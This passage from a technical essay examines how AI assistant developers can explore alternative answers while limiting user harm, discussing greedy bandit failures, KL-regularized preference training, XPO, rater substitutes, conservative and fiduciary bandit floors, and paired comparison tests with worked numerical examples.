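Suppose 70% of users like answer A and 80% like answer B. A developer who doesn't know this shows each answer to one user, then always shows the one with the higher average approval. There is a 14% chance (0.7 × 0.2) that A's first user gives a thumbs-up and B's doesn't. B's average is then zero, and A's can never fall to zero, so nobody sees B again. Slivkins and colleagues describe this as the classic example of greedy failure. Over 10 million answers, each such failure loses about a million good answers, so the expected loss is at least 140,000 good answers. The Lai–Robbins minimum for the same two answers is about 57.

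More data at the start makes the failure rarer. Suppose A's approval rate is well established at 70%, as in the undo example, and B's true rate is 80%. B has a 12% chance of averaging below 70% after ten showings, but only about a 0.6% chance after 100. A short trial therefore removes most of the risk, but showing B to those hundred users is itself exploration.

The failure also matters less when many answers are nearly as good as the best. Slivkins and colleagues cite earlier results in which greedy regret grows more slowly than the number of users because so many arms are near-optimal. This may apply to ordinary advice, which can be phrased acceptably in many ways, but it applies poorly to a hard programming question with only one or two correct solutions.

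### What one answer reveals about another

Greedy choice works better if users' reactions to one answer also give information about other answers. Suppose the developer knew that the approval rates of A and B add up to 150%. Once enough users had reacted to A to show that its rate was 70%, B's rate would have to be 80%, and a greedy system would switch to B without any deliberate exploration.

Slivkins and colleagues call a problem self-identifiable if each inferior arm's average reward is enough to show that the arm is inferior. They studied problems with a finite number of possible reward patterns. On self-identifiable problems, a greedy system's regret grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of users. On other problems, a greedy system that starts with one result per arm has some chance of settling on an inferior arm forever.

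The trap is what they call a decoy, a pattern of rewards that the developer can't rule out in advance, in which an inferior arm keeps its true average but is the best one available. If the true success rates are 70% for A and 80% for B, then 70% for A and 60% for B is a decoy. A system that adopts the decoy keeps choosing A, and every result from A fits what it expects. The chance of falling into the trap may be very small, but the loss then grows with every user.

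This result is only limited support for greedy choice, because in a self-identifiable problem any algorithm succeeds as long as it stops using arms that it has confidently identified as inferior. Greedy choice therefore works only where learning is already easy. Slivkins and colleagues show that it fails in almost every case of several standard problems, including the one in which an arm's reward is a weighted sum of its features. The results are different when the system also has information about each user.

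### Variety among users

A greedy system that accounts for differences between users gives them different answers without trying to explore. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, worked out when this is enough for the system to learn well. In their model, each user has a list of numerical features, such as experience or the length of the query. An arm's average reward for that user is the sum of these features, each multiplied by a weight the system must learn.

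Suppose the reward depends only on the user's experience, on a scale from −1 for a beginner to 1 for an expert. The reward is 0.3 times experience for A and −0.3 times experience for B, so A suits experts and B suits beginners. If the system starts with these reversed, it gives A to beginners, who react badly. Under the model's assumption that the reward is a fixed multiple of experience, those reactions also imply that experts would like A. The system therefore corrects itself before any expert has seen A.

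Bastani and colleagues call the condition they need covariate diversity. However wrong the system's current estimates are, the users to whom it gives each answer must still vary in every feature. Formally, for every vector u, the smallest eigenvalue of

E[X Xᵀ · 1(Xᵀu ≥ 0)]

must be at least some fixed positive number, where X is the list of features and the indicator 1(·) keeps only users on one side of a dividing line. With two arms and this condition, greedy regret grows as slowly as any algorithm's can. With more arms, or without the condition, they prove only that greedy choice succeeds with some probability.

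Raghavan and colleagues point out that covariate diversity is a strong assumption, because it implies that each arm is best for some fixed share of users. The assumption fails if B is better than A by the same amount for everyone, which is quite possible when B is a new model. If B then has an unlucky start, the system has no reason to try it again for any group of users.

*A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (2018) assumes less about users. The greedy algorithm can do well even if an adversary picks users' features, as long as a little random variation is added to them. Regret over T users is at most about √(Td)/σ², ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and σ is the size of the variation, so halving the variation quadruples the bound. The system needs no initial data if all arms share one set of weights, but if each arm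 has its own, it needs a warm start, meaning some observations of every arm. The paper calls the number small, while Raghavan and colleagues call it substantial. A newly added arm has no observations until someone tries it.

Raghavan and colleagues improved the bound for shared weights. If the system learns from users in small batches and the weights come from a known probability distribution, greedy choice does almost as well as any algorithm could on the same problem, with regret of at most about T^(1/3). For 10 million answers, that is roughly 215, compared with 3,160 for √T, ignoring other factors. Under the same conditions, the presence of a majority of users causes almost no extra loss for a minority.

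Greedy choice has also done well on real data. Bastani and colleagues cite a study by Bietti and others in which greedy choice had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets. Slivkins and colleagues, however, who cite a later version of that study, describe the results of large experiments as mixed.

A developer doesn't have to know in advance whether users vary enough. Bastani and colleagues also designed Greedy-First, an algorithm that starts greedily and keeps testing whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should. If they aren't, it switches to a standard method that explores. The test fails only when some arm has had too narrow a range of users, so the developer can identify that arm and drop it instead of exploring. *Adaptive Exploration in Linear Contextual Bandit* (Hao, Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019) describes another algorithm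 that detects favourable conditions and then acts mostly greedily.

AI assistants have unusually varied users and queries, which should help. But these guarantees assume that the developer has measured the features that matter and that reward is linear in them, or nearly so. Slivkins and colleagues also considered a weaker assumption, that similar users get similar rewards from similar answers, and found that greedy choice then fails in almost every case. In the example, the developer could no longer learn anything about experts from beginners' dislike of A. A simple formula seems unlikely to predict how people will react to pages of text, so variety among users is probably not enough by itself.

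### Greedy choice in preference training

A language model's answers already vary because it samples them at random. In their 2025 analysis of greedy sampling, Wu and colleagues prove that this variation can provide enough exploration when KL regularization keeps the model close to its reference model.

In each round of their procedure, the current model and the reference model each sample an answer to the same prompt, and a person chooses between the two. The developer fits a preference model to all the choices so far, then changes the language model to the policy that would be best if the preference model's estimates were exactly right. The procedure is greedy because the developer adds no bonus for uncertain answers. It is still random because the language model samples its answers instead of always giving the one that looks best.

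The proof depends on the limit described earlier, that the best regularized policy changes an answer's probability by at most a factor of e^η, where η = 1/β. With η = 1, an answer that the reference model gives 10% of the time keeps a probability of at least 3.7%, however bad its first ratings are. An unlucky start therefore can't eliminate the answer the way it eliminated B in the classic example.

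Regularization also makes small mistakes cheap. Regret here means the loss on the regularized objective, which is reward minus the KL penalty. In the version with rewards, Wu and colleagues show that the loss in each round is at most η times the average squared error of the estimated rewards. After t comparisons the squared error is roughly proportional to 1/t, and 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T is about ln T. In an ordinary bandit problem, the loss in a round can be as large as the error itself, which shrinks only as 1/√t, and those losses add up to about 2√T. The full bound is

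Regret(T) = O(e^η · d · log(NT/δ))

Here N is the number of preference models the developer considers possible, and d measures how long new comparisons can keep giving results that all the earlier ones didn't predict. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

The factor e^η reflects the risk that the reference model rarely gives an answer that the best policy would give often, which leaves the developer with little evidence about that answer. The factor is about 2.7 for η = 1 and about 22,000 for η = 10. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the factor is necessary. In their simulations, with η = 1 and six possible answers, greedy sampling did about as well as methods that favour uncertain answers, though its total regret was slightly higher.

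Users can get bad answers even when regret on this measure is low. In the earlier undo example with β = 0.1, the best regularized policy gives the better answer, B, to only 2.7% of users. The other 97.3% get the worse answer, and none of their loss counts as regret.

The regret also doesn't count the reference model's answers, which make up half of those compared. Once the new model is clearly better, showing someone the old model's answer for comparison is exploration in the ordinary sense. Paid raters could make these comparisons, but a developer who asked users to make them would still be exploring on users.

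*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) instead measures how soon the developer's reward model ranks the best answer first. "Temperature-zero regret" is the total reward that would be lost by always using the top-ranked answer. Kang proves that for greedy training this total stays below a fixed limit, however long training goes on. The proof assumes that the true reward function is among those the developer considers, and that the best answer always beats the next best by at least a fixed margin. With such a margin, the chance of ranking the wrong answer first falls exponentially as comparisons accumulate, so the losses add up to a finite total.

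Kang's simulation had six possible answers, and the total levelled off after about 100 comparisons. The margin between the best two answers mattered there as well. Kang's program generated random problems until it found one with a large enough margin, on the 47th try.

Kang's limit covers only the top-ranked answers, not the random answers from the current model that people see while the developer collects feedback. It suits a developer who learns from raters and then gives users the top-ranked answer, but not one who learns from live use, where users receive the random answers. The limit also grows exponentially with η, so it can still be very large.

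### Answers the model almost never gives

Xie and colleagues constructed a case in which greedy training fails. It has one query and two answers, with rewards of 1 and 0.5, and the reference model gives the better answer with probability e^(−1/(8β)). For β = 0.01, that is about once in 268,000 draws. In each round, the current model draws two answers for a person to compare. If both are the worse answer, the comparison contains no information, so training leaves the model unchanged for the next round.

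This can go on for ½·e^(1/(8β)) rounds, or about 134,000 at β = 0.01. The better answer has about a 37% chance of never appearing in that time. Yet the penalty at β = 0.01 is so weak that the best regularized policy would give the better answer almost every time.

The result covers values of β below about 0.087. Since η = 1/β, it is easy to set beside the factor in Wu and colleagues' bound:

| β | η | Largest change in an answer's probability (e^η) | Rounds that may pass without progress (½·e^(η/8)) |
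|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 times | not covered |
| 0.1 | 10 | about 22,000 times | not covered |
| 0.05 | 20 | about 490 million times | about 6 |
| 0.02 | 50 | about 5 × 10²¹ times | about 260 |
| 0.01 | 100 | about 3 × 10⁴³ times | about 134,000 |

The two results are consistent. Wu and colleagues' bound also holds at β = 0.01, but there it is so large that it allows far more than 134,000 bad rounds. At β = 1 the bound is informative, and greedy training does well on the regularized measure. But even the best policy at β = 1 could give the rare answer no more than about once in 99,000 times, so a learner that never discovers it loses almost nothing on that measure. A developer who sets β that high has already given up on answers that the reference model almost never produces.

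Xie and colleagues' example also bears on the question Wu and colleagues left open. Both procedures may draw from the same unchanged model until the better answer appears. This suggests that greedy sampling can't avoid some exponential growth in η, although the true exponent could be much smaller than η.

A popular assistant could get through 134,000 rounds in minutes if every user asked the same thing. Most queries are much rarer, although a model can apply what it learns from one query to similar ones. Some answers are also far less likely than one in 268,000. A proof or program that needs an idea the model has never used may have almost no chance of appearing by accident.

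To find such answers, Xie and colleagues propose Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO). It modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. XPO adds one term to the training objective:

α × Σ log π(yᵢ)

Here the yᵢ are answers already drawn from the reference model, π(yᵢ) is the new model's probability of producing each one, and α sets the term's weight. Training minimizes the objective, so the term pushes the model away from familiar answers and towards ones it has rarely tried. Xie and colleagues prove that the number of rounds XPO needs does not have to grow exponentially in 1/β.

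Their tests are less conclusive than the theory. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model for three rounds, using another AI model to choose between answers. XPO scored 29.35 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on another benchmark, Arena-Hard. The same training without the extra term scored 27.33 and 24.9. But the researchers warn that scores can differ by 3 or 4 points between training runs. They also used β = 0.1, a setting where their example of failure doesn't apply.

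Using XPO on ordinary users would be hard to justify, because it seeks out the answers the developer knows least about, and some of those will be rare because they are bad. The reason to have someone other than a user see unfamiliar answers first gets stronger as the method gets better at finding them.

### Comparing with a weak answer

Preference training has another difficulty that more randomness doesn't solve. Wu and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, but some answers are much better than others, especially when a question has one correct solution. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that earlier guarantees for learning from live comparisons get exponentially worse as the range of rewards grows.

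This happens because, under the Bradley–Terry model, a large gap in rewards makes the choice almost certain. Suppose two good answers have rewards of 5 and 6, and the reference model's answer has a reward of 0. People would prefer the first good answer to the reference answer 99.3% of the time and the second 99.8% of the time. A developer would need about 4,000 comparisons for each good answer to detect that difference reliably. If people compared the two good answers directly, they would choose the better one 73% of the time, and about 35 comparisons would be enough.

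This is a reason not to always draw one of the answers from the reference model, as Wu and colleagues do. Chen and colleagues instead periodically replace the model that supplies the comparison answer, so that it improves along with the model in training. They combine this with a bonus for answers that might win more comparisons, and prove that the data required then grows only as a power of the reward range. A stronger comparison answer is more informative for training and better for the user who reads it.

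### Learning from people who don't need the answer

A developer can explore without using real users if raters, volunteers or simulations can compare the answers instead, because the comparison doesn't have to come from someone who needs an answer. This is more practical when the developer needs fewer comparisons.

Researchers at Google DeepMind have greatly reduced that number in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). They trained a 9-billion-parameter version of the language model Gemma. For each prompt, the model generated 16 answers, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model each predicted the winner of every possible pair. The system then requested a verdict on the pair the networks disagreed about most. For example, one prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. A choice between "Positive" and "Positive sentiment"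 would have taught the system almost nothing, so it selected "positive" and "Neutral" instead.

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched ordinary training on 200,000. Only part of the gain came from choosing informative pairs. The system also updated its models after every 64 prompts, whereas ordinary training collected all its data from the original model first. Updating this way with randomly chosen pairs did much better than ordinary training.

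Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold gain, in which a million comparisons would achieve what otherwise takes a billion. They extrapolated this from curves fitted to at most about 200,000 comparisons, so it is much less certain than the tenfold gain.

In these experiments, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback made the choices instead of people. It was much larger than the model in training, which made its preferences harder to learn, but it followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and the learning system assumed the same formula. Real people get tired, disagree with each other and change their minds. Cursor's engineers raise a related objection, that training carries any error in a simulated user into the product.

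The tenfold gain would matter even if people's judgments turned out to be noisier than the simulated ones. At two minutes each, 20,000 comparisons would take about 670 hours, which a small team of paid raters could finish in a few weeks. 200,000 comparisons would take about 6,700 hours.

Paid raters have agreed to the work, and they don't depend on the answers. A rater who approves a command that would delete a week of someone's files doesn't lose their own. Raters can also take time to check facts or run code, which a hurried user may not do. But they are judging answers to other people's questions, so they may not know what the user has already tried, and may prefer a thorough explanation where the user wanted one line. They also can't report whether an edit was still in the code a week later.

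Opt-in testers bring their own tasks, so their reactions are closer to those of ordinary users. A bad answer also does them real harm, although they have accepted that risk. But if too many testers are experts, the results can mislead the developer. Suppose 70% of experts prefer answer A but only 40% of beginners do. If 60% of the testers are experts, 58% of all testers prefer A. If only 20% of ordinary users are experts, just 46% of users prefer A, so the test picks the less popular answer. A developer who knows each tester's level can correct for this by giving beginners more weight, but can't do the same for differences they haven't measured, such as patience with new features.

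Public comparison sites such as Chatbot Arena also have willing participants. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, so they know that the purpose is to compare answers. But they often come to test the models, and may ask puzzles or short questions instead of bringing long, private work. They usually vote before anyone has acted on the answers. Xie and colleagues reported agreement or correlation of about 90% between their two automated chat benchmarks and Chatbot Arena. That makes the benchmarks an inexpensive substitute for the site, but it doesn't establish that the benchmarks or the site can predict how satisfied an assistant's users will be.

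All of these substitutes may also share users' weaknesses. If users reward flattery, raters may too, and a reward model trained on either group's choices will learn to reward it.

A developer can check how well a substitute for experimenting on users works without running a new experiment. Most large services have records of past A/B tests, and raters could judge the same pairs of versions without knowing which one users had preferred. If raters agreed with users about accuracy in nearly every case but about length only half the time, the developer could trust them on accuracy but not on length, where they would do no better than chance. The comparison would be only as reliable as the original tests, and its results might not hold for a very different model.

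Substitutes for exploring on users are most convincing for faults that don't depend on who is asking. A command that deletes the wrong files is a bad answer for beginners and experts alike, and a careful rater can find this out by running it on a spare machine. Preferences about tone, length and how often to ask questions vary more between people and tasks, and raters are worst at judging them. But mistakes about these preferences usually do less harm, so they are often the safest things to explore on users.

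## The case for exploring only above a guaranteed floor

Developers who can't learn what they need from raters or old records can still limit what users lose. They can explore while the assistant's total results stay close to what the baseline would have achieved, and return to the baseline when the total gets too low. Researchers call this conservative exploration. *Conservative Bandits*, by Wu and colleagues, gives the example of a company whose revenue must never fall more than 10% below its current level.

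### A budget for exploration

The floor is a condition that must hold after every round t:

μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

Here μ₀ is the baseline's mean reward, μ(aₛ) is the mean reward of the arm shown in round s, and α is the fraction of the baseline's reward that the developer is willing to risk. With α = 0.1, users as a group must at every point have received at least 90% of what the baseline would have given them by then, so the system can't begin with heavy losses and make them up later.

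The budget is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right. Each baseline answer adds αμ₀ to it, and an answer worth nothing subtracts (1 − α)μ₀.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, starts each round by picking the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, as any UCB rule does. It then calculates what the budget would be after showing that arm, assuming that every arm except the baseline has the lowest mean reward that fits the evidence. The user sees the chosen arm if this pessimistic budget is zero or more, and the baseline otherwise.

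Suppose the baseline, answer A, satisfies 70% of users and nobody has yet seen answer B. With α = 0.1, each use of A adds 0.07 to the budget. B might satisfy nobody, so showing it once could take away 0.63. The algorithm therefore gives A to nine users and B to the tenth. With α = 0.01, each use of A adds 0.007 and B could take away 0.693, so 99 users get A first. The number of users who get A before anyone gets B is (1 − α)/α, whatever share of users A satisfies.

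As evidence builds up, the algorithm needs fewer A answers to offset each new B answer, because it also revalues the B answers it has already given. Suppose B's true rate and its average rating are both 80%. With one alternative and 99% confidence, the simplest margin of error in the paper is √(2 ln(100n³)/n) after n showings. At α = 0.1, B's record is good enough after about 510 showings that the algorithm never has to return to A. By then about 970 users have received A, whose rate is 10 percentage points lower, so the delay has led to about 100 fewer good answers.

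Wu and colleagues compare this with a simpler method, BudgetFirst, which shows only the baseline until the budget could cover the largest total loss expected from an ordinary UCB rule. It then runs that rule without further checks. For 10 million answers, this loss is about 8,600 good answers, ignoring constant factors.

| α | Users who get A before the first B | Users who get A in all, Conservative UCB | Good answers lost | Users who get A in all, BudgetFirst | Good answers lost |
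|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | about 970 | about 100 | about 123,000 | about 12,300 |
| 0.01 | 99 | about 17,400 | about 1,700 | about 1.2 million | about 123,000 |

Never trying B would lose a million good answers, so even BudgetFirst with a strict floor is far better than not exploring.

With K alternatives to the baseline and T answers, the worst-case regret of the two methods grows roughly as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

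BudgetFirst: √(KT) / (αμ₀)

Conservative UCB: √(KT) + K/(αμ₀)

A stricter floor multiplies all of BudgetFirst's regret but only adds a term to Conservative UCB's, and that term grows no faster than the logarithm of T. The added term is smallest when the baseline is nearly as good as the best arm and the other arms are clearly worse, because the system then rejects the bad arms quickly and loses little whenever it falls back to the baseline.

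Some extra regret is unavoidable. Wu and colleagues prove that, when rewards are normally distributed with a variance of 1, any algorithm that keeps the floor has an expected regret of at least the larger of K/(51.5αμ₀) and √(KT)/7.2 for some set of mean rewards. With one alternative, a 70% baseline and 10 million answers, the first figure is larger only if α is below about 0.006%. A 10% floor may therefore add very little regret over the life of a popular assistant. The floor matters much more when there are few answers, as in the first days or for a rare type of query.

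### Different queries and less caution

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to systems that choose an answer according to the user and the query. As in the greedy algorithms for varied users, the reward is a weighted sum of features. The system keeps the set of weights that fit the evidence so far, and shows the most promising answer only if the floor would still hold under the worst weights in that set. The floor on total reward is set relative to what the baseline would have earned on the same queries, so a run of hard questions doesn't use up the budget by itself.

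The extra regret from caution provably stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. In simulations with 100 arms and the tenth-best as the baseline, an ordinary linear UCB rule broke the floor in many of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when α was small, while the conservative version never broke it.

But the conservative version also stayed with the baseline for a long time. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) investigated why by simulating a version of Conservative UCB that was given its exact budget. Its regret was almost the same as that of ordinary UCB. Most of the extra regret therefore came from uncertainty about the budget rather than from the floor itself.

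The new algorithm differs from the earlier ones in two ways. First, the earlier algorithms valued past answers at the lowest plausible average, even though the system had already seen how users reacted to them. The new one adds up the rewards it received and subtracts a smaller margin for luck. Second, when the most promising arm is too risky, the new algorithm looks for another arm that the budget can cover and that might still beat the baseline, instead of going straight to the baseline. In a simulation with ten arms, a million rounds and α = 0.05, the first change alone cut regret by 43%, the second by 12%, and both together by more than 51%. This was the least favourable of the 70 simulated problems. On real joke ratings from 19,181 people, the new algorithm had less than half the regret of the old one.

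Garcelon and colleagues also studied a weaker floor that the system has to meet only at set times, such as when a manager checks the figures every few days. If the checks are far enough apart, the floor adds nothing to the regret bound. But results can then fall far below the floor between checks, and a user who asks for help during such a drop gains nothing from the system's recovery before the next check.

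### When one answer affects the next

Bandit methods assume that the effects of a bad answer end with the round. But a coding agent might reorganize a programmer's files in its third step and break the project. Switching to the baseline model for the fourth step wouldn't undo the damage, and that model may do worse on the broken project than it would have done on the original.

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem. Its algorithm has to judge a whole policy before running it for several steps, and its pessimistic estimate must account for the effect of starting from a bad position. The number of baseline rounds can grow as fast as √T, whereas in the bandit version it hardly grows with time. In simulations of a shop ordering stock, the algorithm never fell below the floor, while the unconstrained version did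 so many times in the first 15,000 steps.

The proof assumes that every policy can eventually get from any situation to any other. This holds for a shop that can always sell its surplus stock, but not for an agent that deletes the only copy of a file. The same paper also covers fixed-length tasks that start afresh each time, where the number of tasks given to the baseline grows only as the logarithm of the total. A developer could approximate this fresh start by running each attempt on a copy of the project and letting the user accept or discard the result. *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a stronger guarantee. Its algorithm keeps performance close to the best that current knowledge allows at every step of every task, with a fixed additional loss, but it also needs assumptions about how the environment behaves.

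Most of these methods need a model of how each action changes the situation, which nobody has for a conversation or a large codebase. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by estimating a new policy's results from old records. It gives a recorded case more weight if the new policy would have been more likely than the old one to produce it. In the undo example, a developer estimating the results of a policy that gives A and B half the time each would count each of the 990 A answers about 0.5 times and each of the 10 B answers 50 times. The estimate is 65%, but half its weight comes from the ten users who got B.

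Daoudi and colleagues limit the largest weights to steady such estimates, and assume that new policies never differ too much from the mix of old ones. The check suits language models in one respect, because a developer can calculate how likely a model was to give any recorded answer. But it is least reliable for a new model that often gives answers the old one almost never gave, and those are the answers a developer most needs to explore.

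### One user's loss and another's gain

The main objection to all these floors is that they apply to a total. Suppose the baseline satisfies 70% of users, α is 0.1, and the assistant has given 900,000 baseline answers. The budget is 63,000, enough to give each of the next 100,000 users a worthless answer. When the system finds a better arm, the budget grows faster. Each answer with an 80% approval rate adds 0.17, so about four of them add enough to give another user a worthless answer, and that user may never be one of those who got a better one.

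*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2020) applies the floor to the rewards users actually give. Conservative UCB's floor covers only the average quality of the answers shown, so bad luck can still push the rewards below it. The stricter floor adds some regret, but the amount doesn't grow with time. It is still a floor on a sum, so it doesn't answer the objection.

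A simple remedy would be to keep a separate budget for each user. With α = 0.1, a user could get one untested answer after nine baseline answers, and someone who asks fewer than ten questions would always get the baseline. But the developer would learn nothing from occasional users, and one terrible answer could still outweigh nine good ones.

### A floor under every answer

In *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020) require the expected reward in every round, rather than the total across rounds, to be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's. They argue that this would protect each patient in a clinical trial, because no treatment would be expected to do much worse than the standard one.

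If B might be worthless, showing it even once breaks the promise, so the system needs another way to learn. Moradipari and colleagues blend a little random variation into the baseline. Suppose the baseline setting satisfies 70% of users, the floor is 63%, and reward changes in proportion along the line between the baseline and an untested setting. Even if the untested setting is worthless, moving 10% of the way towards it gives 63%, which still meets the floor. The system learns from these small changes how reward depends on the setting. Once it has learned enough, it chooses freely among the settings that meet the floor under every plausible set of weights.

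The floor slows learning surprisingly little. The system needs these blends of the baseline only about ln T times, compared with √T for an earlier algorithm, and its regret grows at the same rate as that of a linear bandit with no floor. But the result depends on being able to blend. A developer can move an answer's target length a tenth of the way from 200 words to 400, but can't show an answer that is nine-tenths one command and one-tenth another. Choosing between the two commands at random with those weights doesn't help, because anyone who gets the untested command gets all of it. For separate answers with nothing in common, a floor that applies to every round rules out exploration unless the developer already has evidence that the new answer is good enough.

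Researchers are still extending this approach. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) applies it to several systems that learn together, and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies it to related tasks, again with a baseline whose reward the learner knows.

### A fiduciary promise

A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who must act in a client's interest. In *Fiduciary Bandits*, Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2019) ask how far a recommender could explore under a similar duty. Taken strictly, the duty allows only greedy choice, which means always recommending the option that currently looks best for the user. The paper proposes a weaker requirement that each user's expected result, given everything the system knows, be at least as good as it would be under the default, which is the option the user would have chosen without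 the system.

In the paper's example, three options have fixed but unknown values. The first is equally likely to be worth any whole number from 0 to 30, the second from 0 to 20, and the third from 0 to 10, so their averages are 15, 10 and 5. The first user receives the first option, which is the default. If it is worth more than 10, which happens about 65% of the time, the system can never try anything else. If it is worth 5 or less, the system can try both alternatives. If it is worth 8, the system can try the second option, whose average is 10, but it can offer the third only as part of a lottery, such as a 60% chance of the second and a 40% chance of the third, which has an expected value of exactly 8.

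The lottery is the weak point because it gives a user a 40% chance of an option that the system expects to be worse than the default. London's objection to lotteries that include an unacceptable option therefore applies. Bahar and colleagues also define a stricter promise that avoids this problem, under which the system never recommends an option with a lower expected value than the default. The system could then try the second option but not the third.

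Keeping either promise can make users' results much worse. With 30 options and values from 0 to 30, an unrestricted system can eventually do at least 19 times as well as the best one that keeps the weaker promise. In another case, the stricter promise reduces results by a further factor of more than 6. These are worst cases. When the alternatives are equally likely to have any value in the range and the default is only slightly better on average, the weaker promise reduces users' average result by at most an eighth. In one example, even a system that keeps the stricter promise does about 6 times as well as greedy choice.

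For the undo query, the promise would stop exploration almost at once. If every approval rate was equally plausible at first, B's expected rate after its ten showings is about 58%, below A's 70%. The assistant would have to stop showing B, although B may still be the better answer. If the developer later found an answer C with a 75% approval rate, the assistant could show B to 30% of users and C to the rest, and each user's expected result would still be 70%. So the promise lets the developer use an improvement for further exploration instead of passing all of it on to users.

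### A separate limit on harm

The methods so far apply the floor to the same reward the system is trying to raise. *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints* (Daulton, Singh and colleagues, 2019) applies it to a second measure instead. The paper describes a system at Facebook that chose the quality at which to upload each user's video. Higher-quality video is better to watch, but its files are larger, so uploads take longer and fail more often. The system tried to raise quality while keeping each upload's chance of success at least (1 − α) times what it would have been under the existing policy.

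For each upload, the algorithm draws one plausible model at random, as Thompson sampling does. It rules out every quality setting that would fall below the floor if that model were true, then picks the best remaining one. Because it checks only one plausible model rather than the worst one, it has no formal guarantee.

Daulton and colleagues compared their algorithm with two versions of Kazerouni and colleagues' algorithm in 1,000 simulated problems. The version with a floor on the total ended up breaking the floor for individual cases more than 40% of the time at larger values of α. The total stayed above its floor throughout, which supports the objection to sums. The version with a strict floor for each case never broke it, but hardly moved away from the baseline and so learned little. Daulton and colleagues' algorithm broke the floor slightly more often at first, then settled on a policy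 that rarely did and had much lower regret than the strict version.

They then ran live tests on a service with millions of uploads a day. Every version without the constraint made uploads less reliable, while many versions with it improved both quality and reliability. But the team chose α by A/B testing each candidate setting, so some users had more failed uploads before the team knew which settings were safe. Daulton and colleagues also point out that a floor relative to the baseline preserves the baseline's unfairness. If the old policy often failed for people with slow connections, the new one can too.

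This approach seems the most useful for an assistant, because a developer could try to increase user approval while separately limiting, for example, commands that delete files. Gains in one measure then can't offset losses in the other. However, rare harms still take many uses to detect.

### What the guarantees assume

The developer needs to know, or at least estimate, how good the baseline is. Wu et al. and Kazerouni et al. both show that estimating it during the experiment changes the regret only modestly. A baseline that keeps changing causes more trouble. If a developer releases a checkpoint every five hours and uses each one as the baseline for the next, small permitted losses can add up. With a floor of 99% of the previous version, quality could fall to 37% of the original after 100 releases, or about three weeks. Comparing every release with one fixed version would prevent this.

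Most of the proofs also assume that each arm's average reward for a given query stays the same over time. Wu and colleagues have a version for alternatives whose rewards change arbitrarily, but it still requires a constant baseline, and its added term grows with 1/(αμ₀)² instead of 1/(αμ₀). With α = 0.1 and a 70% baseline, that factor is about 204 instead of 14.

The ratio of nine baseline answers to each untested one assumes that the lowest possible average reward is zero. Suppose a developer scores a destroyed file as −4, and an untested version might destroy one every time. Each use of that version could then reduce the budget by 4.63, and the system would need 67 baseline answers to make up for it. The proofs also require extreme rewards to be rare enough for averages to settle quickly. If the reward is a thumbs-up, the guarantee covers only users' approval.

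It is hard to tell how much developers of assistants use such floors. Cursor's rule against releasing a checkpoint with a significant regression looks similar, but it applies to test suites and doesn't guarantee users' results. *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems* (2022) describes a closer match for voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri, which must choose the app or service to handle a spoken request. Its method limits how far a new policy may depart from the current one, with tighter limits for shopping than for entertainment. The researchers trained and evaluated it on recorded decisions from a working system, which doesn't show that any assistant has used it to explore on live users. Facebook's video uploads are better evidence that such limits can work in a live service, but a failed upload is a harm the company can count immediately.

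## How few users need to see the worse answer

Developers can also reduce users' losses by running tests that need fewer participants. An ordinary A/B test needs about 16,800 users to tell a 70% approval rate from a 68% one, mainly because users and their questions differ so much. An expert with an easy question may like either version's answer, while a beginner with a vague question may like neither. If each person judges both versions on the same query, most of that variation cancels out.

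Suppose 67% of users would like both answers, 29% would like neither, 3% would like only A and 1% would like only B. The approval rates are then 70% and 68%. Only the 4% who like one answer and not the other help the developer choose, and three-quarters of them favour A. About 29 such people are enough to tell 75% from 50% with the usual 80% power, so the developer needs about 720 users in all (29 ÷ 0.04). The saving is smaller if reactions to the two answers are less closely linked:

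| Like only A | Like only B | Users needed if each judges both |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | about 720 |
| 12% | 10% | about 4,300 |
| 22.4% | 20.4% | about 8,400 |

In the last row, whether a user likes A is unrelated to whether they like B. The developer still needs only half as many users as in an A/B test, because each user tests both versions.

### Merging two rankings

Search engineers can make this comparison without asking users to do anything extra. In interleaving, they merge the results of two ranking systems into one list and use clicks to judge which system supplied the more useful results. The best-known method, team-draft interleaving, takes turns between the two rankings, each time adding the highest result that is not yet on the list. A click on a result counts for the ranking it came from.

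*Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of interleaving for the holiday-rental site Airbnb. Suppose the old system's top five apartments are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, in that order, and the new system's are 2, 3, 1, 6, 7. A coin toss determines that the old ranking goes first.

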